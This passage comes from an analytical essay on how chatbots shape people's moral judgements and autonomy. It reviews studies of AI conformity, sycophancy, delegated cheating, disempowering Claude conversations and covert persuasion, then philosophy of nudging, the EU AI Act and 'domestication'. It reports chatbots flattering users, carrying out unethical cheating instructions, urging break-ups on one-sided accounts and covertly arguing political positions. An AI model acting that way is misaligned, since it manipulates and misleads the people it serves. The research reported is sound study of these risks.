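The researchers then measured how far each group's answers were from those of people who had answered alone. The average distance was 1.12 for the group with the actors, 1.23 for the group whose AI gave reasons and 1.56 for the group whose AI gave none. Venerina and colleagues treat a short distance as conformity, and conclude that an AI that gives reasons influences people about as much as a human majority does.

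The researchers' description of their method suggests the opposite. They wrote the scripts to contradict the answers of people who had responded alone. Suppose those people rate pushing the man at 2 out of 5 and the voice recommends 5. A participant who ignores the voice and says 2 is at a distance of 0 from their rating, and one who obeys it is at a distance of 3. A short distance would then mean resistance, and the AI that gave no reasons would have had the most influence.

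The interviews afterwards fit the researchers' interpretation better. People who had heard only the AI's answers tended to dismiss it as soulless or badly trained, while some of those who had also heard its reasons said the reasons had made things clearer. So the reasons changed how people regarded the AI, but the experiment doesn't settle whether they made people more likely to agree with it. Good reasons made no such difference in the experiment by Landes, Francis and Everett.

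Participants also gave each answer twice, once aloud and once on a private form. With the human actors, 56% of the spoken answers differed sharply from the written ones. With the AI, the figure was 2.6% when it gave reasons and 0.8% when it didn't. People seem to have gone along with the human group to avoid standing out, while privately keeping their own view. They seem to have felt little of that pressure from the AI.

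Venerina and colleagues infer that the AI really changed people's minds when it gave reasons. But people who heard no reasons were even more consistent between what they said and what they then wrote, and the researchers think the AI barely influenced them. Consistent answers may therefore mean that a person changed her mind or that she ignored the AI both times.

Several people who had heard the AI's reasons said the decision was still entirely their own. They may have been right, but people aren't very good at judging this. Venerina and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Krügel and others in which people tended to follow ChatGPT's advice on moral dilemmas and underestimated its influence on them.

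### Advice that takes the user's side

In ordinary use, chatbots are more likely to agree with users than to argue with them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than human advisers did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had blamed the poster in every case, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The models are from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better or worse.

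Cheng and colleagues then tested how this affects people. In two experiments, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four disputes from the forum, and read a reply that either backed them or told them they were wrong. In another, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table compares participants whose adviser took their side with those whose adviser criticised them.

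| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or a machine-like reply | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real dispute, live conversation | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The tone of the reply made no difference to these results. People trusted the advice less when they believed an AI had written it, but it swayed them just as much. Labelling advice as AI-written would therefore do little to protect people from flattery. The flattering replies may have had this effect because they were less likely to mention the other person or how the dispute looked from their side.

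The main weakness is that the experiments had no neutral adviser. An earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), gives the instructions for the live conversations. One chatbot had to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable and justified, and the other had to treat it as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Afterwards, people's belief that they were in the right averaged about 5.2 out of 7 with the first chatbot and 4.2 with the second. If people who had talked to nobody would also have averaged 5.2, the whole difference came from the criticism rather than the flattery. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the lack of a neutral adviser, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval.

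Being more willing to apologise is also not always better. The forum had blamed the people in the imagined disputes, but nobody had judged who was at fault in the real ones. Some of those participants were presumably in the right, and a chatbot that condemned them regardless may have made them feel guilty without reason.

The claim about dependence in the paper's title rests on what people said they would do. People whose AI adviser had flattered them were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions, and they rated its advice as better and more trustworthy. A single session can show that people want to return to an adviser, but not that they are unable to manage without it.

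### From opinions to conduct

Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute. Of those whose adviser had criticised them, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those whose adviser had backed them. A letter is closer to conduct than a rating is, although writing an apology for a researcher is easier than delivering one in person. The donation experiment by Maier, Wong and colleagues showed that convincing advice doesn't always change conduct.

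AI may have a larger effect on people's conduct when it carries out the act for them. Tom could ask an assistant to add four taxi rides he never took to his expense claim. He could also tell it to get him as much money back as possible, or give it last year's inflated claims to learn from. The last two methods would let him profit from a false claim without telling the assistant to make one.

In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had people instruct machines to perform tasks in which cheating paid. An earlier version of the paper, *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, reports that people sought more cheating when they could set a general goal or supply training examples instead of having to tell the machine what to do. This was true whether they chose to delegate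 the task or had to.

The researchers also had people write instructions in ordinary language for either a language model or a human helper. People didn't always ask the machine to cheat more than they asked the human to. But the machines were far more likely than the humans to carry out completely unethical instructions. Adding an explicit ban on cheating at that particular task made the machines cheat less often, but usually didn't stop them altogether.

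If Tom asks a human bookkeeper to claim for taxi rides he never took, the bookkeeper may refuse, which forces Tom to think about what he is asking or at least embarrasses him. An AI assistant that simply complies removes that check. AI could therefore make people behave worse without changing their moral opinions, since Tom may believe throughout that false claims are wrong. This matters outside the laboratory because people already hand such work to AI. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, gives tax forms as one example.

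These experiments don't show that delegating makes people less honest. The participants may have been just as willing to cheat beforehand, and held back only by the discomfort of spelling it out. To find out whether delegating makes people cheat more on their own, researchers would have to observe the same people later, without a machine to delegate to.

### Moral verdicts in real conversations

Experimenters decide what their chatbots will argue for, but in everyday use people decide what to ask. The best evidence about what they ask is still the set of Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic, took from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could disempower the user in one of three ways:

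- **Reality distortion potential:** the chatbot could leave the user with false beliefs, for example by confirming her suspicion that her family is spying on her.
- **Value judgement distortion potential:** the user hands moral judgements over to the chatbot, for example by asking again and again whether she was wrong and accepting each verdict.
- **Action distortion potential:** the user hands over actions that ought to express her own values, for example by sending her boyfriend a break-up message that the chatbot wrote.

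Severe cases were rare. The most common type, severe reality distortion potential, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe cases involving moral judgement or action were rarer, though each type occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases of reality distortion potential daily.

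The averages also hide large differences between topics. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with about 5% on health and less than 1% on software development. Because software made up about 40% of all the conversations, the average understates the rate for people who use a chatbot mainly to talk about subjects such as their marriage.

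In the severe cases about relationships, the chatbot called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave or block them, presumably after hearing only one side. Users asked for these judgements and seldom disputed them.

The researchers usually couldn't tell whether potential harm was actual harm, because that depends on the user's own values, which they couldn't see. They compare the chatbot to a doctor, who controls a patient's prescriptions and much of what the patient knows about her illness. A doctor could misuse that power, but most patients are better off having a doctor. Similarly, suppose Nadia asks a chatbot five times whether she should report Tom and accepts its answer. If she would have reached the same answer after a week's reflection, the chatbot has saved her that week without distorting her judgement.

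Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user acting on a conspiracy theory that the chatbot had endorsed, or regretting a message that it had written ("it wasn't me"). They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%, but no case in which the chatbot had clearly distorted someone's value judgements. This is only mildly reassuring, because people who regret taking a chatbot's moral advice may never return to tell it, and people whose values have shifted may not regret the advice at all.

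Users tended to rate conversations with disempowerment potential positively. The exception was conversations with signs of a distorted action, which got fewer positive ratings than average, probably because the users had noticed that something was wrong. Conversations in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs got more positive ratings than average, probably because those users still believed what the chatbot had told them.

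The figures are approximate. A version of Claude classified the conversations, and over 95% of its classifications were within one level of a human's. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a moderate case classified as severe still counts as agreement. The researchers also saw each conversation separately, so they couldn't tell how many moral verdicts a user asked for that month. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate and severe potential became more common, even within the same topics. People may have come to rely more on the chatbot, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

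### Covert and open persuasion

Many people fear that a company could slowly change what its users believe without their noticing. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. The topic is political but has a moral side, since one of the three statements participants rated was that everyone should be guaranteed enough income to live on.

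The researchers built their own chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday purposes. After four weeks, they randomly divided the users into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against the user's position on basic income whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, users in one of these two groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their position.

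Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have moved 21% of participants to the chatbot's side. The covert persuasion would have moved about 1%, which is too small to distinguish from no effect.

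The covert chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, even after the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. When it did raise the subject, it typically spent about 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People whose usual topics gave the chatbot more openings heard more than twice as many of its arguments as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded, so rarity alone doesn't explain the weak effect. A passing remark in a conversation about something else probably isn't very convincing.

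Users of the covert chatbot were slightly more likely to find it biased and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. The researchers had told the chatbot to be restrained. A company that pushed harder would have more influence but would also be easier to catch.

These results are reassuring about a chatbot that slips moral opinions into conversations about holidays or spreadsheets, but less so about one that people ask for moral advice. Someone who asks whether to forgive her sister has raised the subject herself, wants an answer and may discuss it for half an hour, which is much closer to the open conversation. The main difference is that the open chatbot argued against people's views, while the models that Cheng and colleagues tested mostly took the user's side. In practice, chatbots may therefore harden moral opinions more often than they reverse them.

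Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, so the 21% may not last. They did follow up an earlier part of the study, in which they paid users to talk to the chatbot about social media and it gave half of them an unusually favourable account. This shifted attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations at first and by 0.101 three weeks later, so about 60% of the effect remained. The follow-up included more than 2,500 people, so it is a better guide than the 47 people in Hong Kong. It suggests that the effects of a conversation last for weeks but shrink.

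Eight weeks is short compared with a childhood spent asking a chatbot about right and wrong. The weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect of the covert persuasion was building up, but they don't cover ten years of use, or people who were never told they were in a study.

### Whether talking to an AI improves moral reasoning

None of these experiments tested whether people reasoned better about a new moral problem afterwards. A rating that falls from 7 to 6 is an improvement only if 6 is the better answer. The chatbot in Hong Kong made the same people stricter about some acts and more lenient about others, depending only on their first rating. This is good evidence that the chatbot influenced their judgements, but it doesn't show whether those judgements improved.

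There is stronger evidence that AI can improve factual beliefs. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average. More accurate beliefs can lead to better moral judgements, since someone who wrongly believes that her neighbours are plotting against her will probably treat them badly. But correcting a false belief with evidence is easier than helping Nadia weigh honesty against the welfare of Tom's daughter, where the facts may not be in dispute.

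The critical adviser in Cheng and colleagues' experiments came closest to success on a moral question. Its replies were more likely to address the other person's side, and people became more willing to make amends. This was probably an improvement for those who really were at fault, but always blaming the user shows no better judgement than always excusing them.

A fairer test would include people who were at fault and people who weren't. Suppose there are 100 of each, and a flattering chatbot leads 50 in each group to apologise, while a harsh one leads 75 in each. The harsh chatbot produces more apologies, but neither helps people tell whether they were at fault. A chatbot that led 80 of the people at fault but only 20 of the others to apologise would have improved their judgement.

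## When guidance respects a person's autonomy

A chatbot that led people to make the apologies they owed would improve their conduct, but it might do so by frightening them or leaving out every reason to stay silent. Guidance can therefore produce a good decision that is hardly the person's own. Philosophers disagree about what makes a decision someone's own, so the same software can respect autonomy on one account and violate it on another.

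### Endorsement and independence

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out that people have desires about their desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want to be free of that craving. If he lights up, he acts on a desire he rejects. Gerald Dworkin developed a similar idea into an account of autonomy, in which a person reflects on her motives and either accepts them or tries to change them. On this view, guidance respects her autonomy if it helps her act on desires she endorses.

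Danaher (2019), in *The Ethics of Algorithmic Outsourcing in Everyday Life*, draws three conditions for autonomous choice from Joseph Raz's work. An autonomous person has the mental abilities to form plans and carry them out, has adequate options, and is independent, meaning that nobody coerces or manipulates her.

Suppose a streaming service has thousands of films and explains clearly how autoplay works and how to turn it off. A viewer still watches until 2 a.m. most nights and wishes she didn't want to. She easily meets Raz's conditions, but she acts on a desire she rejects. Now suppose her employer secretly slows down news sites so that staff will give up on them. When she finds out, she is pleased because she had been hoping to read less news. She endorses the result, but her employer manipulated her.

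Each account has a weakness that the other helps to repair. A person's approval can be a product of the influence, as when Bob came to approve of the conspiracy theories his recommender had shown him, so endorsement counts for little unless the person's reflection is free of manipulation, which Dworkin also required. Some restrictions that people choose for themselves would fail Raz's conditions if those were read strictly. Danaher, for example, uses software to block distracting websites while he writes. This removes options, but he thinks it makes him more autonomous, because his distractibility also interferes with what he wants to do. A website is a distraction only if he would, on reflection, prefer to be writing, so Raz's independence condition depends on endorsement too.

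Danaher also treats autonomy as a matter of degree, with diminishing returns. A viewer offered 40,000 films may be no freer than one offered 400, and may find it harder to choose.

### Which tasks to hand over

In his paper on AI assistants, Danaher considers three objections to relying on them: that people's abilities will degenerate, that they will lose their freedom, and that their relationships will suffer. He thinks none is decisive, but each is a reason for people to be slow to hand over some tasks.

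The case for handing tasks over goes back at least to the mathematician Alfred North Whitehead, who wrote in 1911 that civilisation advances as people become able to do more things without thinking. He compared thought to cavalry charges, which need fresh horses and should be saved for decisive moments. The writer Nicholas Carr replies that people who save mental effort may lose the ability to think hard when it matters. He cites an experiment with a puzzle about ferrying missionaries and cannibals across a river. People whose software showed the permitted moves solved it faster at first, but those without this help eventually made fewer wrong moves and, eight months later, better remembered how to solve it.

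Danaher accepts that people get worse at tasks they hand over, but thinks this often doesn't matter. His bank's app sorts his spending into categories and suggests ways to save. He no longer keeps a running total in his head, and he saves more each month. He found budgeting tedious and wanted only the result, so he has lost little. The loss would be serious if he were likely to need to budget without the app, if his thinking got worse in general, or if he valued budgeting itself. He adds that AI assistants could particularly help people who are short of money or time, because scarcity takes up attention they need for other problems.

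The worry about freedom is that recommendations will replace people's own choices. The scientist David Krakauer contrasts the abacus with the calculator. Skilled abacus users can still do sums without the abacus because they have learned to picture it, while calculator users are no better at arithmetic than before. Krakauer expects AI recommenders to be more like the calculator. Danaher replies that a good filter can help a person choose when there are too many options. A user who can't see why an app recommends something may still have a good reason to trust it, such as its past record. And nobody's preferences are entirely their own creation, since churches and governments shaped what people wanted long before software did.

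This last reply shows that the problem is old, but an old problem can still be harmful. In his 2019 chapter, Danaher himself argues that algorithmic tools threaten autonomy in some new ways. Even in the earlier paper, he concedes that companies may design assistants around their own profits, and that individuals can't deal with every such risk without help from regulators. He advises people to avoid an assistant if they could easily manage the options without it and they object to its maker's motives or power. He thinks they have little to fear if the options are overwhelming and the motives acceptable.

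The objection about relationships comes from the philosopher Evan Selinger, who criticised apps that send affectionate messages automatically. One of them, BroApp, texted a man's girlfriend so that he could spend more time with his friends. Selinger thinks such messages are deceptive. Danaher disagrees, because a man could write three sincere messages on Monday and schedule them for the rest of the week. Danaher finds it harder to answer Selinger's point that an affectionate message is sometimes valuable because the sender is thinking of the other person at that moment, which software can't do for him.

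That doesn't apply to every message. If a traveller's partner only wants to know that his plane has landed, it makes no difference whether he or his phone sends the text. People also say "I love you too" without thinking. Danaher argues that if absent-mindedness is the problem, critics of the apps need to explain why an automatic reply from a phone is worse than a habitual one from a person.

Danaher therefore advises handing over tasks that matter for their results, provided one is unlikely to have to do without the assistant, and keeping those worth doing for their own sake. Dividing a restaurant bill is clearly a task to hand over. Moral decisions, which Danaher mostly leaves aside, usually matter in both ways. It matters for Tom that Nadia decides fairly about his false expense claims, but he might also reasonably mind if she gave them no thought herself. For mixed cases, Danaher advises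 making sure that the assistant doesn't take over completely. Nadia could let it check the firm's rules and then decide for herself what to do about Tom.

### Influence that goes unnoticed

People can apply this advice only if they notice that software is guiding them. Susser argues in *Invisible Influence* that they often don't. He draws on Martin Heidegger's observation that someone using a hammer attends to the nail and notices the hammer only when it breaks. Designers try to make software just as easy to overlook, because people want to read a message or find a restaurant without thinking about the app. But the app may be choosing which options each person sees and how they appear. Susser concludes that people who have stopped noticing the technology are very easy to manipulate.

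He defines manipulation as hidden influence on someone's decisions. It violates autonomy because manipulated people act for reasons they don't understand and so can't endorse. It often makes them worse off too, since people usually look after their own interests when left to decide for themselves.

One of his examples is a fitness app, Garmin Connect. When a user had walked less than usual, the app showed a graph of the decline beside a list of ten healthy work habits, one of them an advertisement for a $40 sleep programme. Another example is Uber, which used to show its drivers a coloured map of where demand was high, along with the exact extra pay. In October 2015 the company removed the figures but kept the colours, so drivers accustomed to heading for the red areas no longer knew what they would earn there.

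These people were looking straight at their screens but didn't notice that a health tip was an advertisement, or that an old signal no longer came with a price. The hidden purpose seems to matter more than the unnoticed device, since most people forget they are wearing glasses without being manipulated by them. Habit still helps explain why people miss hidden purposes, because a driver who has followed the red areas for a year is unlikely to ask each morning what red means.

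Influence that people don't notice is hard to resist because they can't object to it, but it isn't necessarily strong. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, covert arguments had far less effect than open ones. The covert arguments were still more disrespectful, because users couldn't argue back.

Susser wants designers to make software more noticeable at times, even if this makes it less smooth to use. He also wants companies to disclose what they are trying to get people to do and how, and to have a strict duty to act in users' interests.

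### Persuading, nudging and manipulating

Suppose a health app is meant to get more people vaccinated against flu. It persuades a user if it explains how the vaccine would change her risk and lets her weigh that against a sore arm. It nudges her if it reserves an appointment that she can cancel with one tap. It manipulates her if it shows "only two places left" when there are forty, or waits until she has been reading about a death from flu to press her to book.

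The same default can be either a nudge or a form of manipulation. If the app tells the user that it has reserved a place because most people forget, she can judge that reason for herself. If it puts the notice where she is unlikely to see it, the designers are relying on her ignorance. Manipulation doesn't always depend on secrecy, though. Someone who tells his sister "if you loved me, you'd lend me the money" may be manipulating her even though she knows exactly what he is doing.

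The main defence of nudges is that they are unavoidable and leave people free. A canteen has to put something at eye level, and a pension scheme needs a default for employees who never fill in the form. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that it is pointless to wish such arrangements away, since every choice has one. Anyone who dislikes the suggested option can still choose another. Sunstein accepts that officials should use nudges openly, without manipulation and only for legitimate purposes.

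Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, replies that options can be arranged in some way without anyone designing the arrangement to steer people. Many old cities' street layouts developed gradually, and calling this "urban planning" doesn't show that planners are inevitable. For many choices, rewording the options also makes little difference. But Koralus agrees that some defaults have to stay, because nobody has time to consider every choice.

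Sunstein seems right that a canteen has to arrange its food somehow. But a company can choose not to rearrange the shelves for each customer, so his point doesn't show that it may do so.

Personalisation also makes nudges harder to debate in public, because people no longer see the same ones. Sunstein has suggested that personalised nudges could help the people who need them and spare everyone else. Koralus asks who would choose to buy an assistant that gave them warnings they disliked. He infers that these nudges make sense mainly if someone other than the user controls the assistant.

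The freedom to refuse also becomes less valuable when a system keeps adapting to its users. Stuart Mills gives the example of Facebook's news feed, which selected about 300 posts a day from roughly 1,500. Users were formally free, since the other 1,200 were still available, but he points out that such systems are hard to escape because they keep learning from people and nudging them. Users have to keep refusing, whereas Frederick the Great's subjects could simply ignore him when he pretended to love potatoes to get them to eat the crop.

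A user can still delete the app, as Danaher would point out. That is a good answer to concerns about autonomy when the app is a feed used to pass the time, but a weaker one for an Uber driver, who would have to give up the work as well as the app's directions.

### Questions instead of nudges

Koralus thinks that modern life may present people with more decisions than they can handle without AI, but that if they let AI arrange their choices, they will end up with "autocomplete for life". He proposes building AI that helps people inquire, as a good philosophy tutor does. The tutor makes sure a student has faced the important questions about a subject, but doesn't try to convert her to the tutor's own view. Such an AI would resemble the Socratic assistant, but Koralus wants it to help with every kind of decision and to belong to the user. She would control its settings and keep her conversations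 private, and she could choose among competing systems.

His standard for success is "erotetic equilibrium", from the Greek word for questioning. A judgement is in equilibrium if the person would keep it no matter which relevant questions she considered. It doesn't matter who raises a question, so long as she changes her mind by her own standards. She also doesn't have to deliberate about everything. Someone who has stocked his fridge sensibly can eat whatever he finds there, and would probably stand by the choice if he thought about it later. A default can likewise respect autonomy if it matches what the person would have chosen after reflection.

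Koralus admits that questions can steer people as well. In his example, he is ordering dinner in a hurry. He would normally choose fish and vegetables, and would choose the same after careful thought. Then the delivery app asks, "Have you seen what's most popular today in your area?" He worries that he is missing out and orders something else. The question leads him to a choice he wouldn't endorse on reflection, even though it removes no options and contains no falsehood. He therefore requires the system to aim to help users reach judgements they would still hold after further questions.

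That rules out the delivery app, but a system built with good intentions could still steer people through its choice of questions. Suppose one chatbot asks Nadia who would pay for the daughter's care if Tom lost his job, whether she has ever broken a rule herself, and how she would feel if a friend reported her. Another asks who is paying for the invented taxi rides, what would happen if everyone made such claims, and what she would say to an auditor. All six questions are fair, but the first chatbot will probably make her more lenient and the second more severe. The chatbot in Hong Kong that changed people's moral ratings also worked largely by asking questions.

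Koralus would partly solve this by taking the questions from communities that seek the truth about a subject, and letting users choose which to join. He recognises that no method can finally settle which questions are appropriate. A user who joined a community of conspiracy theorists might get only the questions its members like to ask. A practical safeguard would be to let Nadia ask for the questions that someone on the other side would put to her. If her view changes whenever she switches chatbots, she has good reason not to act on it yet.

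### Five questions for any piece of guidance

These arguments suggest five questions about any guidance. Does the person know that the software is steering her, and towards what (disclosure)? Can she see and weigh the reasons for it? Would she still accept it after learning how it works and thinking it over (endorsement)? Can she easily refuse it, and keep refusing (exit)? Whose goal does the guidance serve?

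Here are three examples of guidance. A route app defaults to a road that uses less fuel but takes a minute longer, and shows the faster road beside it. A bank's app detects that a customer, Omar, tends to overspend on Friday evenings, so every Friday at six it shows him how much is left of the monthly limit he set. Leila tells a chatbot that her partner went to bed in the middle of an argument, and the chatbot replies that he is emotionally unavailable and that she should leave him.

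| | Fuel-saving route | Spending prompt | Verdict on a partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Good: both roads are on the screen | Partial: Omar may not know why it arrives at six | Partial: Leila may not know that chatbots tend to take the user's side |
| Reasons | A minute against some fuel | His limit and what he has spent | Plausible, but based only on her account |
| Endorsement | Likely, unless the driver is late | Likely, since he set the limit | Doubtful until she has calmed down and heard from him |
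| Exit | One tap | A switch in the settings | Easy to close the chat, hard to undo a break-up |
| Whose goal | The driver's, and that of people who breathe the fumes | Omar's | Leila's, mixed with the company's wish that she come back |

The default route respects the driver's autonomy, even though it serves other people as well as the driver. A driver who doesn't care about fuel can choose another route with just a tap.

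The spending prompt also passes, but a loan offer based on the same data would fail if the bank sent it at eleven on Friday nights because Omar tends to say yes when he is tired. Even if the terms were accurate and he could decline, the timing would serve the bank at his expense. One check is to imagine telling him how each message works. He might be grateful to learn that the prompt arrives at six because that is when he usually starts spending, but he would probably be furious to learn why the loan offer arrives at eleven, and the offer would stop working. Guidance that depends on the user's ignorance is very likely to fail on endorsement as well as disclosure.

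The verdict on Leila's partner respects her autonomy least, although she asked for it and nobody at the company meant to mislead her. The reasons may be good if her account is complete, but the chatbot cannot check whether it is. It would respect her autonomy more if it said that it had heard only one side, asked whether he often walks away from arguments, and suggested that she talk to him before deciding. If he were hitting her, it should put her safety first and tell her where to get help.

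The five answers can't be added up into a score, because how much each one matters depends on the decision and on the other answers. Hidden influence matters more when it affects whether someone leaves her partner than when it affects which song she hears next. A way to opt out is of little use to someone who doesn't realise that she is being steered.

### What European law forbids

The European Union's AI Act makes some manipulation illegal. Its Article 5 has banned certain AI practices since 2 February 2025, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a German regulator's summary. The first ban concerns manipulative techniques. As the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain, it applies only if all of these conditions hold:

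1. A company or other organisation puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal techniques, which work outside a person's awareness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
3. The aim or the effect is to distort behaviour materially. The techniques must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
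4. This causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

A companion ban covers systems that exploit vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but not proof that the system impaired an informed decision. Breaking either rule can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

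The Commission's guidelines don't bind the courts, but they show how it understands the wording. In its view, "purposefully manipulative" covers systems that manipulate people without a human intending it. A chatbot might pick up such techniques from its training data, or from human feedback that rewards them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* likewise concludes that the ban doesn't require an intention to manipulate. The Commission would prohibit a well-being chatbot that exploited users' vulnerabilities and pushed them into exercise so extreme that some were likely to have heart attacks, even if its makers had only wanted to keep users healthy. But the ban doesn't apply if the manipulative behaviour is incidental and the company has taken suitable precautions.

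The Commission reads the bans narrowly because the fines are so high, so most everyday attempts to influence people remain lawful. Companies may persuade people openly, with accurate information and respect for their choices. Under Recital 29, part of the Act's preamble, ordinary advertising that complies with other laws isn't manipulative in itself. The Commission would also allow a language course that used subliminal techniques with the learner's informed consent.

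The Commission would allow a therapeutic chatbot to use subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because the discomfort is temporary and the health benefit outweighs it. Susser would presumably call this manipulation, since the influence is hidden. The Commission says the bans are meant partly to protect autonomy, but in practice they do not cover violations of autonomy without significant harm.

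Neither the fuel-saving route nor Omar's Friday message comes close to the threshold. The late-night loan could cross it if hidden targeting drove him into serious debt. The Commission lists over-indebtedness among the economic situations the accompanying ban may cover, so his case would be stronger if he was already deep in debt. A single bad verdict on Leila's partner would probably be lawful. A companion app that made her emotionally dependent and put her at risk of suicide could be illegal.

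Other laws close some of the gaps. EU consumer law prohibits misleading and aggressive commercial practices even when they cause no significant harm, and the Digital Services Act bans online platform interfaces that deceive or coerce users. A 2026 amendment to the AI Act, described in the Slovenian regulator AKOS's guide *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, added two prohibited practices to Article 5 and left the bans on manipulation in place. *Regulating AI* (Zhong et al., 2024) notes criticism that Article 5 protects people too little and proposes stronger wording for both manipulation bans.

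## Whether "domestication" describes what is happening

People could come to depend on AI without the manipulation or serious harm that European law forbids. A commuter might follow ten thousand navigation prompts, each harmless and welcome, and end up unable to cross her own town without them. Whether "domestication" is a good word for this change depends partly on its stricter meaning in biology.

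### What biologists mean by the word

*A universally applicable definition for domestication* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2025) defines domestication as the evolution of a nonhuman population in response to an anthropogenic niche, meaning surroundings that human activity creates, such as fields, houses and rubbish dumps. The definition doesn't require human control, though most people think of domestic animals as ones that humans control. A population is domestic once it can't sustain itself outside the niche, where its deaths outnumber its births.

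Defining domestication by direct human control would exclude most dogs, since between 76% and 83% of them live outside it. That definition also gives a misleading picture of how domestication starts. Dry rice farming attracted red junglefowl, the ancestors of chickens, and people took more than 500 years to make chickens part of their diet. Under the new definition, body lice are domestic because they need human clothes, but horses aren't, because herds can sustain themselves without people.

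If something similar is happening to people, it could happen without a machine being in charge or anyone planning it. A company that only wanted to shorten journeys could create surroundings that its customers later can't do without, much as rice farmers did for junglefowl.

Domestication differs from taming in that it happens to a population rather than an individual. A hand-reared wolf may be tame, but wolves still thrive where there are no people. A stray dog that bites anyone who comes near isn't tame, but it belongs to a domestic population that lives off human settlements. Animals can also breed in captivity without being domesticated. Foxes breed on fur farms, for example, but those that escape can still thrive in the wild. The drivers in the British speed trial were more like these foxes than like dogs, because they went back to speeding as soon as the system was off.

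Lord and colleagues say that the concept of domestication shouldn't be applied to humans at all, because humans define the niche and "cannot be more or less adapted to it". Calling people domesticated is therefore an analogy. It can still describe a population that fits its surroundings and can't manage outside them, but the test has to be something other than births and deaths, such as whether people can still find their way or settle a quarrel.

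### Comfort as the way in

In *Will You Be AI's Pet?*, a lecture at Gresham College in London, the computer scientist Matt Jones (2026) starts with his dogs, who have good food, healthcare, toys and affection, and do no work. Their wolf ancestors gave up freedom for security by staying near human campfires, where they found warmth and scraps. Jones thinks AI could domesticate people in the same way, through comfort and convenience rather than force. He uses five animals to describe how such a life might go. The table lists them roughly from the most open to the most enclosed.

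| Life | What AI does | What is left to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | Helps without supervising | Leaving, refusing and ignoring it |
| Dog | Orders the groceries, spots illness before any symptoms, arranges stimulation and company | Little need to provide for oneself, and fewer choices |
| Reptile | Sets up a structured environment | Choices within designed boundaries |
| Bird | Keeps people safe in a system too rigid for their abilities | Intelligence and creativity, but in a cage |
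| Fish | Engineers the whole environment | A healthy life until something goes wrong |

Nearly all house cats are domestic by the biological definition, including those without owners, even though a cat can leave the house and hunt all night. Lord and colleagues cite a study that ran cameras for 4,000 nights in a Mediterranean forest with scattered farms, and the cats appeared only at farms still in use. They could leave any one house but still needed to live near people. Similarly, a person may be free to delete every app on her phone but still need one to find her way, if her town has taken down its road signs because everyone has an app.

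Jones's alternative is human "re-wilding", named after the practice of restoring land by interfering with it less. Designers would leave people more room to choose for themselves, even inefficiently. He contrasts two uses of sensors in older people's homes. One system detects falls and unusual routines and alerts somebody else. His team's project at Swansea University instead gave residents their data as heatmaps, objects and AI-generated stories so that they could interpret it themselves.

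Re-wilding is attractive when the main risk is a wasted afternoon, but less so when an eighty-year-old has fallen in the kitchen and needs an alarm to alert someone. Wolves in the wild also starve and freeze, so re-wilding can't mean withdrawing help everywhere, and Jones's lecture gives no rule for deciding where to withdraw it. *Forging Better Futures* (2026), his later lecture, comes closer to one. A walking stick helps an injured leg recover, but if it takes too much of the weight, the body adapts to relying on it. Help becomes dependence when it removes the effort that would have rebuilt the ability. This is a good reason to withhold some help from people who are learning or recovering, but it gives hardly any reason to withhold a fall alarm.

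### Behaving like a simple machine

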